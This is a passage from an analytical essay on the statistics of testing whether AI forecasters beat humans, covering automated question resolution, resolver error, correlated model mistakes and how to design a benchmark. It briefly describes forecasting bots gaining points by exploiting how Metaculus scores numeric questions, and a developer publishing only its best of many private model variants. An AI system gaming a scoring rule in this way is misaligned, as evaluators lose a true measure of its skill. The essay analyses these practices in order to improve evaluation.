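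The people who answer also change from question to question. Football fans may answer the football questions and epidemiologists the ones about disease, so the median on each question describes only the people who chose it, not a fixed "Metaculus community". Suppose 200 people answer a question in the Cup, and the 54 committed forecasters say 70% while the 146 occasional ones say 50%. The plain median is 50%. If the committed forecasters update often enough for their forecasts to get three times the weight, they count as 162 people against 146, and the median becomes 70%.

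ForecastBench's survey of the public had less of this problem because Karger and colleagues assigned questions at random, so each question had a similar mix of respondents.

In the autumn 2026 Cup, which runs until 1 January 2027, the Metaculus community is competing against a guest forecaster, Kiko Llaneras, and Metaculus will add $2,500 to the prizes if the Community Prediction wins (Metaculus, 2026). Only the community's forecast gains from averaging. A community win would show that the combined forecast of the people who chose to answer beat one person's, but most of those people might still have done worse than Llaneras individually.

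## Writing and resolving questions automatically

On most forecasting platforms, people write and resolve the questions, which limits how many a test can include. FutureSearch, the company behind Bench to the Future 2, says it takes more than 1,000 hard questions to tell a good forecaster from a great one. The spring contest between bots and Pros had 99 questions. Metaculus' *MiniBench*, a series of two-week bot tournaments, uses automated questions, at some loss of question quality.

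AI agents can write and resolve forecasting questions at a much larger scale, but any outcome they record wrongly adds processing error to the scores. Survey offices face the same risk when they sort written answers into categories.

### From news article to outcome

*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes and resolves questions, which researchers at FutureSearch tested between September 2025 and January 2026. They began with 2,500 texts about current events, called "seeds", of which 2,000 were news articles and 500 were revenue forecasts for large US companies. Without seeds, language models tend to repeat themselves or propose topics too broad to resolve.

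An AI agent reads each seed, searches the web and proposes between one and seven rough questions. Without the search, models had asked about events that were no longer possible, such as the 2025 launch of a space mission already postponed to 2026. Another agent then adds precise rules for resolving each question. This produced 14,073 questions.

Other agents then check every question and keep only those that get the top mark for quality, the top mark for clarity, and a verdict that an AI agent will "very certainly" be able to resolve them. Another agent makes a quick forecast for each question. The researchers had planned to use these forecasts to remove questions with near-certain answers, but they found so few that they kept them. After the system removed duplicates, 1,499 questions remained, or about 11%.

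The agents wrote the questions around the start of October 2025 and asked about events up to the end of December. In January, three copies of an agent running Google's Gemini 3 Pro looked up each outcome. They disagreed on 131 questions, and an agent running Claude Opus 4.5 settled those.

### What the human checks found

Bosse and colleagues paid expert forecasters to rate 149 of the questions. The experts accepted 75.2%, called 16.8% trivial or uninteresting, and rejected 8.1% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

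An expert also resolved 100 randomly chosen questions by hand, which took 13 minutes each on average. At that speed, the full set would have taken about 325 hours. The expert found four errors in the automatic results. The system had reversed two outcomes, one in each direction, and had answered two questions that it should have annulled.

| | Found in 100 questions | Estimated rate | 95% interval |
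|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that needed annulling | 3 | 3.9% | 1.1% to 8.4% |
| Wrong resolutions, including missed annulments | 4 | 4.9% | 1.6% to 9.8% |

The estimates are slightly above 3% and 4% because the calculation starts by treating every possible rate as equally likely, which pulls a small sample's result upwards.

Bosse and colleagues conclude that their system beats Metaculus, which has annulled about 8% of its questions. But the interval for their system's rate includes 8%, and the experts' rejection rate was also about 8%. The comparison may also favour the system because its questions ran for less than three months, while many Metaculus questions stay open for years, which leaves more time for problems to arise.

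The system itself annulled only five of the 1,499 questions. If 3% needed annulling, about 40 flawed questions stayed in the set with outcomes. All five annulments came from the Claude agent. The Gemini agents, which on their own would have annulled none, tended to accept search snippets without checking whether the rules allowed the source. Automated coding of survey answers can have a similar weakness. *AIn't Nothing But a Survey* (2025), a study of language models sorting German responses, warns that the models' results could differ greatly from human coding, partly because many respondents give answers with no real content.

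Questions about obscure events are especially hard to resolve as No. One question was whether the US Treasury would add at least five names linked to Venezuela to a sanctions list. The Gemini agents wrongly resolved it as No because they found no news of the additions. A lack of news is good evidence that a major event, such as an attack on Greenland, did not happen, but poor evidence that a government database was not updated.

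### Do stronger models score better?

Bosse and colleagues reasoned that better forecasters should score higher on good questions, so they tested five models of different strength. Each model based its forecasts on web research that an AI agent had already collected.

| Forecasting model | Model that did the research | Brier score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | 0.134 | 0.123 to 0.146 |
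| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 0.149 | 0.141 to 0.157 |
| GPT-5 Mini | GPT-5 | 0.155 | 0.146 to 0.163 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.165 | 0.155 to 0.176 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.179 | 0.168 to 0.191 |

Larger models beat smaller ones from the same family, and the newest model came first in every one of 10,000 random redraws of the questions. A constant forecast of 29%, the share of questions that resolved Yes, would have scored 0.207, and even the weakest model did better. The questions therefore separate stronger models from weaker ones. The gap between the GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 models is harder to interpret, because the two families worked from different research.

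More effort also seemed to help. On 500 of the questions, Gemini 3 Pro's score improved from 0.141 to 0.132 when agents first researched and forecast several smaller questions related to each one. Bosse and colleagues call the improvement significant, but it appeared in 94.4% of redraws, just short of the usual 95% standard. The agents researched the smaller questions two days later, so part of the gain may have come from newer information.

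The models overestimated how often events would happen, with average forecasts between 37% and 42% when only 29% of the questions resolved Yes. Many questions asked whether an institution would carry out an announced plan within three months, and the answer was almost always No. A forecaster who had learned that the question writer often asked such questions could score better without knowing more about the world. Miscalibration accounted for 0.018 of GPT-5's Brier score, so correcting it completely would have lowered the score to 0.131, slightly better than Gemini 3 Pro's.

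Questions from other automatic methods show different patterns. Of the questions Wang and colleagues produced for past dates, 62% resolved Yes. Paleka and colleagues warn that questions written from news articles are often about oddly specific events that happened even though a sensible forecaster would have given them a low probability.

### Random mistakes in the outcomes

Suppose that a resolver records 4% of outcomes the wrong way round, at random. An event with a 95% chance then gets a Yes with probability

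0.96 × 0.95 + 0.04 × 0.05 = 0.914

*Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* gives the same formula for mislabelled data and notes that such errors pull the apparent odds towards even. A forecaster who correctly says 95% has an expected Brier score of

0.914 × 0.086 + (0.95 − 0.914)² ≈ 0.080

With correct outcomes, the score would have been 0.0475. If a share ε of outcomes is wrong, the expected score of any calibrated forecast *p* rises by ε(2*p* − 1)², so the increase is largest for confident forecasts.

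| Forecast, equal to the true chance | Expected score, all outcomes correct | Expected score, 4% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 70% | 0.210 | 0.216 |
| 95% | 0.0475 | 0.080 |
| 99% | 0.010 | 0.048 |

Suppose two forecasters answer the same questions, half about events with a 95% chance and half about events with a 45% chance. One knows which events are which and gives the correct probabilities, while the other knows only the average and always says 70%. If every outcome is recorded correctly, the better-informed forecaster's average Brier score is better by 0.0625. If 4% of outcomes are recorded wrongly, that lead shrinks by 16%, to 0.0525.

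If two forecasters are calibrated, wrong outcomes always shrink the sharper one's expected lead by a fraction 4ε, where ε is the probability that a question's recorded outcome is wrong. A calibrated forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.25 minus the average of (*p* − 0.5)², so the sharper forecaster leads by the difference between the two averages. Wrong outcomes add 4ε times each forecaster's average to their score, which shrinks the lead by the same fraction.

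Random errors of this size therefore shrink good forecasters' leads but rarely change the ranking. The expert checked 100 outcomes and found two that were the wrong way round. At that rate, a lead would shrink by 8%, which is about 0.001 for Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.

Wrong outcomes also reward hedging, since the best forecast for the 95% event becomes 91.4%. *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) describes this as a general effect of noise in the outcomes. Hedging gains only 0.001 under the Brier score, but the gain can be large under a logarithmic score. If an event is certain to happen, a forecaster who says 99.9% beats one who says 96% by 4 head-to-head points when outcomes are recorded correctly, but loses by an average of 11 when 4% of them are wrong.

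If organisers know the error rate, they can correct the Brier score. Let *S* be the score against the recorded outcome and *S′* the score against the opposite one. The corrected score is

((1 − ε)S − εS′) / (1 − 2ε)

On average, the corrected score equals what the forecaster would have scored if there had been no errors. But checking 100 questions leaves the error rate ε very uncertain, and the correction assumes that mistakes occur at random.

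### When the mistakes aren't random

Survey researchers have reason to doubt that assumption. In *Measuring and Detecting Errors in Occupational Coding*, Belloni, Brugiavini and colleagues recoded the job titles of 2,790 older Dutch people using specialised software and an expert. Even at the level of the broadest job categories, the original codes disagreed with the new ones for 28% of last jobs and 30% of current jobs. Disagreements were more common for men than for women and varied by industry. For last jobs, they were also more common among the self-employed and people with more education. These errors would bias a study of how education affects careers, and a larger sample would not remove the bias.

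Checking one coder against another helps only if the two make different mistakes. *Coding Text Answers to Open-ended Questions* (He and Schonlau, 2021) compared two human coders with two quite different statistical models on three sets of survey answers. The two models' estimated chances of error were correlated at 0.95 to 1.00, so a second model added almost nothing. The human coders were more accurate and less alike, but they tended to struggle with the same answers as the models.

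Language models share mistakes too. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models to judge which of two responses was better. Three leading models from different companies were right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.56.

Resolving questions is a different task, but the figure gives an idea of how reliable agreement between resolvers might be. Suppose two resolvers are each wrong 5% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, they would both be wrong on 0.25% of questions. With a correlation of 0.56, they would both be wrong on 2.9%.

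The FutureSearch system used the Claude agent only when its three Gemini agents disagreed, so it missed any mistake that all three shared. The two Gemini agents with the same prompt disagreed on 70 questions, while the one with a different prompt disagreed with each of them on at least 100. Using another company's model for every question might help, but it is unclear how much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer share more errors, but Hossain and colleagues found about as much correlation between companies as within one. Wang and colleagues' system has a similar weakness at the writing stage, because the agent that reviews questions comes from the same model family as the agents that write them.

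A shared mistake is more serious when the forecaster resembles the resolver. Random errors narrow the better forecaster's lead, but errors that the forecaster and resolver share can reverse it. Suppose a question asks whether a law will be adopted by December, and the news reports only a provisional deal. A resolver that misreads the rules records Yes. A forecaster that misread them the same way and said 85% gets a Brier score of 0.02 (lower is better), while one that read them correctly and said 5% gets 0.90. If the question had correctly resolved No, the scores would have been 0.72 and 0.003.

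Gemini 3 Pro was both the main resolver and the top-ranked forecaster in the FutureSearch test. It led GPT-5 by 0.015, and about 14 of the 1,499 questions would account for that lead if they were like the one above. That example is extreme, and there is no direct evidence that such questions produced the lead. Gemini 3 Pro forecast from GPT-5's research, so it could not have repeated its own search errors, but it could have misread a question's rules the same way when forecasting and when resolving. A person could check this by resolving the questions on which the two models' forecasts differed most.

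### Annulments and numeric scores at Metaculus

Human-run tournaments have processing errors too. In spring 2026 Metaculus annulled 30 of its 327 questions (9%). It annulled only one of the 100 questions it gave to the Pros, but 29 of the 227 that only bots answered. A split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. Metaculus may have checked the Pros' questions more carefully or replaced flawed ones. If so, careful human review can achieve a lower rate than either the 8% historical average or FutureSearch's 4%.

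Annulling a question treats all forecasters alike, but it can remove surprising events from the test. One of the three flawed questions in the FutureSearch sample failed because a US government shutdown stopped the agency from collecting the data. With that question annulled, a forecaster who had foreseen the shutdown would get no credit.

The rule that rejects the very worst numeric forecasts, so that bots are never penalized for them, could also affect rankings. If the fifth-place bot would have lost 500 points on a rejected forecast, counting it would have moved that bot down at least five places, although the leading bots probably had few rejected forecasts.

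The bots that put all their probability on whole numbers gained points because a Metaculus score on a numeric question depends on how much probability the forecaster gives to a narrow slice of the range around the answer. Suppose the software divides a range from 0 to 150 aircraft deliveries into 200 slices. Only 151 of them contain a whole number. A bot that moves all its probability into those slices can give each about 1.32 times as much, which adds 100 × ln(1.32), or about 28 points, whatever the answer is. On a range from 0 to 50, the same method would add about 137 points.

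Metaculus converts such questions when it finds them, but the spring bot team did best against the Pros on numeric questions, leading by an average of 3.5 points on 21 of them. It trailed by 2.5 points on yes/no questions and by 5 on multiple-choice questions. Without the numeric questions, the bots would have been about 2.8 points behind instead of 1.25. Metaculus warns that these samples are too small for firm conclusions, and the lead may reflect real skill with numbers.

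## How to test a claim of superhuman forecasting

The Total Evaluation Error framework is the closest anyone has come to applying survey thinking to AI evaluation. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, built it from total survey error and generalizability theory, a method for estimating how much a test result depends on the examiner, the task and the occasion.

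### Errors that more questions don't reduce

In many AI evaluations, one model answers a set of items and another model, the judge, grades the answers. The average grade depends on the items, the prompt wording and the judge that the researchers chose, and it varies a little when they run everything again. Leaving out some smaller terms, the variance of the average is

σ²(items)/N + σ²(prompts)/V + σ²(judges)/J + σ²(items × judges)/(N × J) + σ²(reruns)/(N × V × J × R)

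for N items, V prompt wordings, J judges and R runs of each combination. The items × judges term covers disagreement between judges about particular answers. Adding items shrinks every term that is divided by N, but the prompt and judge terms stay the same size. Researchers who use one prompt and one judge therefore get an ever more exact measure of how the model does with that prompt and that judge.

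Messing had AI judges score 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. With 100 matches, the ordinary 95% interval from one judge and one prompt contained the average over all the judges and prompts reasonably often. With 2,000 matches, it did so only 78% of the time. A biased source of forecasting questions also makes the interval less reliable as the number of questions grows.

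In the April 2026 version of the paper, the ordinary standard error was 43% too small for a safety test and 57% too small for MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. In a later revision, it was 53 to 70% too small in two applications. A standard error that is 70% too small makes the confidence interval less than a third as wide as it should be.

The best way to reduce error depends on the test. In the safety test, disagreement between judges about particular answers accounted for 44% of the variance, while prompt wording accounted for less than 5%. Messing calculated that using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. MMLU needs no judge because it has an answer key, so its researchers should spend money on more items first.

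Forecasting tests don't need a judge, because events settle the questions, and the nearest equivalent is the person or system that resolves them. The equivalent of the prompt is the software around a model, which can matter a great deal. Terminal-Bench 2.0 ranks AI agents on 89 computing tasks, and its published intervals reflect only the variation between repeated runs. By those intervals, four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models were clearly different. When Messing also allowed for the choice of tasks and software, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs. A claim that one language model forecasts better than another needs the same allowance, though a claim about a named bot needn't allow for the choice of software, which is part of the bot.

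Messing acknowledges that the framework can't show whether the items represent what researchers want to measure. For example, a toxicity test that omits coded hate speech would give precise but incomplete results. The framework therefore leaves out validity and coverage, which cause much of the doubt about forecasting benchmarks. It also leaves out interactions between the tested model and the judge, so it would miss cases where a forecaster and a resolver misread a question in the same way.

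### What the score should estimate

Organisers can't properly calculate an interval until they decide what the score estimates. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish two possibilities in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 800-3). "Benchmark accuracy" is performance on the exact questions in a benchmark, while "generalized accuracy" is performance on the wider universe of similar questions.

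According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy need different confidence intervals. The usual formula, which divides the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions, is valid for generalized accuracy but gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy. On a set of difficult science questions, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Both results can be correct because benchmark accuracy covers only the questions asked, while generalized accuracy concerns the wider set of questions that could have been asked.

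Forecasting has a complication that exams don't. An exam question has a fixed answer, but the outcome of a forecasting question is partly luck. If two forecasters differ by ten percentage points on an event with a 50% chance, the gap between their Brier scores has a standard deviation of

2 × 0.10 × √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.10

from the luck of the outcome alone. Over 100 such questions, that gives a standard error of 0.01. Running the AI many times on the same questions would remove the variation between runs, but not this luck. Even a claim restricted to the exact questions in a forecasting benchmark therefore needs an interval that allows for events having gone differently.

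*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) describes a procedure for judging whether a score supports a broader claim. Researchers first state the claim precisely, then list the conditions under which the score would support it. They gather evidence for and against each condition and narrow the claim to what the evidence supports. For forecasting, the first step is already difficult because "superhuman" can mean several things.

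### Four claims

| AI forecasts better than… | Whom or what the claim covers | Comparison it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The public | All adults in a named country | The AI against a random sample of adults, including those with no interest in forecasting |
| Top individuals | Everyone who met a stated standard of accuracy before the test | The AI against the average score of a sample of these people |
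| An expert team | Teams of such people, working as they normally do | The AI against each team's joint forecast |
| The market | All contracts on named platforms above a stated trading volume | The AI against the price at the moment it submitted its forecast |

The standard for top individuals has to come from earlier results. In Metaculus's spring 2026 contest, the highest-ranked bot, GreeneiBot2, had an average peer score of 20.5. According to the Metaculus leaderboard, the ten Pros averaged 22.6, which is 2.1 points above the bot, and the best of them scored 25.3, which is 4.8 points above it. Some of the 4.8-point gap is luck, because the best Pro's interval ran from about 19 to 32 and nobody knew beforehand who would come first.

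The AI researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan expect that AI won't "meaningfully outperform" trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They argue that much of the error in such forecasts is unavoidable and that people are already close to the best possible accuracy. Astral Codex Ten, which quotes the prediction, expects a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive answer after two. To settle it, organisers would need geopolitical questions, a definition of "meaningfully" and more than one team with tools, since a result against a single team may not hold for others. Splitting 40 experts into four teams of ten would give at least a rough idea of how much teams differ.

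In a comparison with a market, the timing of the price matters most. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) compared language models with prices on Manifold. A market's closing price reflects news up to the moment the question resolves, but the models had no information from after their training cutoffs, so the study also used the last price recorded before each model's cutoff. A bot that searches the web should be compared with the price at the minute it submits its forecast, because an older price would give the bot credit for having read later news.

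The traders who set the market price also differ from question to question. Li and colleagues describe Polymarket's traders as a self-selected global pool and consider them a more representative comparison for AI in practical use than trained forecasters. But an obscure contract may have few traders, and they may be badly informed. EconoTimes reported that crowd forecasts were biased on some very important subjects, so a claim to beat the market should include results by subject.

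### A design for the test

No organiser appears to have run a fully adequate test of any of these claims. The design proposed below applies ordinary survey practice to forecasting, and nobody has tried it as a whole.

The organisers would start by publishing the frame, the list from which they draw questions. Good Judgment has said it would like public and private decision makers to nominate topics, and the questions to cover several formats and time horizons. Organisers could collect a few thousand nominations, sort them by subject and horizon, and draw questions at random within each group. They should also publish the questions they didn't draw. An AI system can easily answer those too, which would show whether the drawn questions were typical, at least for the AI.

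Forecasts should be live, since the outcomes of past events can leak into a model's training data or search results. In *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), Metaculus noted that most claims of parity with the best humans relied on past events, and that nobody had reliably reproduced those results in large live tests.

The AI and the human forecasters should answer the same questions by the same deadline. Suppose each side's Brier scores have a standard deviation of 0.20 across questions, and the two sides' scores on the same questions have a correlation of 0.72. The difference between their scores then has a standard deviation of 0.15 if they answer the same questions, compared with 0.28 if they answer different ones. With different questions, the test would need about 3.6 times as many on each side to be as precise.

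To calculate a p-value from paired forecasts, organisers can follow *AIA Forecaster*. Alur and colleagues took the difference between the two sides' scores on each question and shifted the differences so that they averaged zero. They then resampled the questions 10,000 times to see how often chance alone would produce a gap as large as the observed one. They note that this ignores variation in the model's output between runs, so organisers should also run each AI system several times.

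Equal time and information means different things for different claims. If the claim is that AI reasons better from the same evidence, both sides should get the same documents and nothing else. If the claim is that AI forecasts better in practice, each side should use its normal tools, including AI tools for the humans. In both cases, the organisers should score only the forecast standing at the deadline.

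Other rules also need to be public before the first question opens:

- **Entries.** Each developer names one system per claim. Messing cites evidence that Meta tested 27 private versions of its Llama 4 model on Chatbot Arena before launch and published only the best score.
- **Prices.** Where a market exists, everyone sees the current price. The organisers also score a copy of that price as if it were an entrant, and report questions without a market separately.
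- **Missing answers.** The organisers fill each gap with the usual Yes rate for that type of question, which they have published in advance. They also report the result without those questions.
- **Resolution.** People who haven't seen the forecasts decide outcomes and annulments, and a second person independently checks a random sample.

### How good is "as good as"?

A claim that one forecaster is "as good as" another needs a margin, which is the largest gap that the organisers consider unimportant. The Forecasting Research Institute's July 2026 post did not give one.

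Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss a similar problem in weather forecasting. Policymakers can use a benchmark to choose between weather models only if its scores reflect the consequences of their decisions. The Brier score has a simple link to consequences. Suppose a client can insure against a loss of $1 million and buys insurance whenever the forecast probability is higher than the price, as a share of the loss. If the price is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and $1 million, the average cost of imperfect forecasts is

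½ × Brier score × $1 million

This follows from adding up the client's mistakes. If the loss occurs, a client relying on a forecast of *p* is uninsured at every price above *p*, and the avoidable costs average (1 − *p*)²/2. If it doesn't occur, the client has wasted money at every price below *p*, which averages *p*²/2. Both are half the Brier score on that question, so a gap of 0.01 in Brier score costs this client an average of $5,000 per decision. That sum would matter to some clients but not others, so organisers need to state their margin and the reason for it.

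The table uses a margin of 0.01. A positive lead means that the AI has the better Brier score.

| 95% interval for the AI's lead | Verdict |
|---|---|
| +0.012 to +0.030 | Better, by an amount that matters |
| +0.002 to +0.018 | Ahead, but perhaps by too little to matter |
| −0.006 to +0.008 | As good as the humans |
| −0.007 to +0.037 | Not meaningfully worse, and possibly much better |
| −0.020 to +0.029 | Undecided |

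The bottom row is the interval for Cassi against the superforecasters on ForecastBench's market questions in August 2026.

Organisers who choose the margin after seeing the results can change the verdict. In the spring contest, the bot team's head-to-head score had an interval from −4.87 to 2.37. The bots would count as being as good as the Pros with a margin of 5 points, but the result would be undecided with a margin of 4, because the Pros' lead could have been larger than 4 points. Metaculus named no margin and warned that the result "should not be confused with a tie".

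Showing that two forecasters are equally good takes a lot of data. If the true gap is zero and the paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.15, an 80% chance of getting the whole interval inside a margin of 0.01 requires

n = (3.24 × 0.15 / 0.01)² ≈ 2,360

independent questions. The 3.24 is the sum of 1.96, for the width of the interval, and 1.28, which allows for luck in either direction. Showing that a system with a true lead of 0.02 is better by more than the margin would take about 1,760.

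### Linked questions

Those numbers hold only if the questions are independent, which Freiesleben and Zezulka list among the conditions for generalising from a benchmark score. Forecasting questions often aren't independent, since one election can settle ten questions about who wins, by how much and what happens to the currency. A forecaster who misjudges the election will probably do badly on all of them.

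Survey researchers have the same problem when they interview ten households in one village instead of ten in different places. They measure the loss of information with the design effect. For questions in groups of *m*, whose score differences have a correlation of *r* within each group, it is

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

The variance of a group's average is the sum of *m* variances and *m*(*m* − 1) covariances, divided by *m*². Each covariance is *r* times a variance. Dividing by the variance of an average of *m* independent questions gives the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. With groups of 10 and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, so 500 questions give an average about as precise as 500/1.9 ≈ 263 independent ones would.

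| Group size | Correlation within groups | Design effect | What 500 questions are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 455 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 263 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 3.7 | 135 |
| 50 | 0.1 | 5.9 | 85 |

Even a weak correlation within groups matters if the groups are large. The relevant correlation is among the per-question differences between the two sides' scores. It may be lower than the correlation among the outcomes, because a surprise that worsens both sides' scores equally cancels out in the difference.

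Results from the same question asked for several dates also form a group. In August 2026, the superforecasters' 521 resolved results on ForecastBench's dataset questions came from about 110 questions. If results from the same question had a correlation of 0.3, the 521 results would carry about as much information as 250 independent ones.

Organisers can get a valid interval without estimating the correlation between questions if they redraw whole groups of linked questions at random, rather than single questions. They need to define the groups before seeing the scores. Shocks such as a war or a stock market crash can also link questions in different groups, which is a reason to spread a test over many months.

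With 500 questions in groups of 10 and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the standard error of the AI's lead is 0.15/√263, or about 0.009. The smallest margin that gives the test an 80% chance of showing "as good as" is about 0.03, which is larger than superforecasters' 0.026 lead over the best AI model in 2024. A test of this size can detect a lead like that one, but it can't support a useful claim of equality. For a margin of 0.01, the organisers would need about 4,500 questions grouped the same way.

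### A published error table

Organisers could publish a short table next to the score. Suppose the AI leads by 0.015 in a live test with 500 questions and ten experts. These figures are invented, but organisers could measure each of them.

| Source of error | How organisers measure it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of questions | Redraw whole groups of linked questions | Standard error 0.009 |
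| Choice of experts | Redraw the experts | Standard error 0.006 |
| Variation between AI runs | Run the system several times | Standard error 0.002 |
| Coverage | Score each type of question separately | Lead of 0.030 where a long data series exists, and zero elsewhere |
| Missing answers | Score with gaps filled and with those questions dropped | Lead of 0.014 or 0.015 |
| Market prices | Separate questions with and without a market | Lead of 0.013 or 0.017 |
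| Wrong outcomes | Check 100 outcomes by hand | Two reversed, which hides about 0.001 of the lead |

The three standard errors combine to √(0.009² + 0.006² + 0.002²) = 0.011, which gives an interval from −0.007 to 0.037. An interval that treated the 500 questions as independent and ignored the other two sources of error would run from 0.002 to 0.028. With that narrower interval, the organisers would announce that AI had beaten the experts, while the fuller interval shows only that AI isn't meaningfully worse.

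The other four rows don't belong in the interval, because they describe possible biases rather than random scatter. Coverage matters most in this example because the AI's whole lead comes from questions with a long data series. A client who asks about unprecedented events therefore has no reason to expect any advantage.

### Objections

One objection is that there is no agreed population of questions for a forecasting test to sample from. For example, AI's skill at conditional forecasts is still hard to judge, although Alexander wrote in November 2026 that the Forecasting Research Institute should have a better measure within a few months.

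A test must state which population of questions it covers, but people don't have to agree on that population. Official statisticians face a similar dispute about who counts as unemployed, so the US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes six measures. A benchmark could publish separate scores for each type of question and let readers weight them. If an AI system leads by 0.02 on data-rich questions and trails by 0.01 on the rest, it is ahead for any reader who gives data-rich questions more than a third of the weight. Weighting doesn't help with types of question that the frame omits.

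The cost of experts is a more serious obstacle. Alexander says hiring a superforecaster team costs thousands of dollars and takes several weeks. FutureSearch's system took five minutes and used $8 of credit to estimate the chance that US respiratory infections would halve by 2040. It answered 7%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%.

Suppose ten experts each spend half an hour on a question at $50 an hour. Each question then costs $250, so 500 questions cost $125,000 and 4,500 cost more than $1.1 million. The cheapest improvement is to ask one question per event, because the same $125,000 would then buy 500 independent questions instead of the equivalent of 263. Giving each question to fewer experts also saves money, but it weakens the human forecast and so changes the claim being tested. Organisers with a fixed budget can still make an honest claim with a wider margin, such as "within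 0.03 of the experts".

Some developers may reply that a benchmark only has to rank systems correctly, which it can do even if its questions don't represent any wider set. That is often a fair defence when choosing between AI systems. Many systems use the same few models, so a question that is hard for one is probably hard for its rivals. Rankings on ForecastBench's market questions are also fairly stable. Dominus reports that their correlation levels off at around 0.8 to 0.9 after 50 days, though only about 70% of the systems in the top quarter stay there.

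The defence is weaker for comparisons between AI and people, whose strengths differ more than those of two AI systems. In the spring contest, the bot team beat the Pros on numeric questions and lost on the other types, so a different mix of question types could have reversed the overall result. Freiesleben and Zezulka also cite research showing that gains on one machine learning benchmark often fail to carry over to related tasks. A system's first place on a leaderboard is a good reason to choose it over the system in 20th place, but weak evidence that it would beat a team of experts on a client's questions.

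### Trading profit

Some people in the industry think making money is a better test than any benchmark. Astral Codex Ten's July 2026 essay reports that a founder of Preseen said its AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. FutureSearch said it was beating the stock market by 25%, with a portfolio designed not to depend on whether the market rises or falls.

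Profit has advantages as a test of forecasting skill. The questions are still open when the bets are placed, so the answers can't leak. A forecaster who copies the market price earns nothing before fees and loses money after them. The people on the other side of each bet also have a financial reason to try hard, which tournament volunteers may not have.

Profit is closely related to an ordinary forecasting score. Suppose a trader believes an event has probability *p* when the price is *c*. If the trader sizes bets by the Kelly criterion, their money is multiplied by *p*/*c* if the event happens and by (1 − *p*)/(1 − *c*) if it doesn't. The logarithm of that multiplier, times 100, is the trader's head-to-head score against the market. Over a series of bets, the logarithm of the trader's total growth, times 100, is therefore the sum of these scores, not their average.

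Turning $35 into $2 million multiplies the money by about 57,000, a gain of 100 × ln(57,000), or about 1,095 points. If the trader always finds contracts priced at 50% whose true chance is 55%, the average gain is 0.5 points per bet. About 2,200 such bets would be enough, or 73 a week for seven months. This ignores fees and assumes that the trader makes the bets one after another. An AI could therefore make a fortune with an edge of half a point per question, which is far too small to detect in a contest with 99 questions.

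The profit reflects the speed and volume of the AI's betting as well as its accuracy. Astral Codex Ten notes that plenty of people beat prediction markets but may need hours to find each mispriced contract, while an AI can bet on hundreds of markets every week. The founder also said that the AI couldn't repeat the result, because it had already taken the easiest profits and similar AIs were now competing for the rest. Much of the profit may have come from mispriced small markets that few skilled people had time to check. That would be a commercial advantage, but it wouldn't show that the AI forecasts better than an expert team looking at the same question.

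The stories also come from winners, since a founder whose bot lost its $35 has little reason to mention it at a conference. If 65,536 people each started with $35 and repeatedly bet everything on a fair coin toss, on average one of them would win 16 times in a row and end up with about $2.3 million. Such luck is a poor explanation if the AI made thousands of small bets, but only a full trading record could show that it did.

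To use profit as evidence, a developer would have to name the account before trading starts, disclose every other account it runs, and publish each bet with its time and price. Independent analysts could then calculate the average head-to-head score per bet, with an interval that allows for linked bets. Even then, the result would support only the claim about beating the market, and only for the contracts the AI chose to trade.
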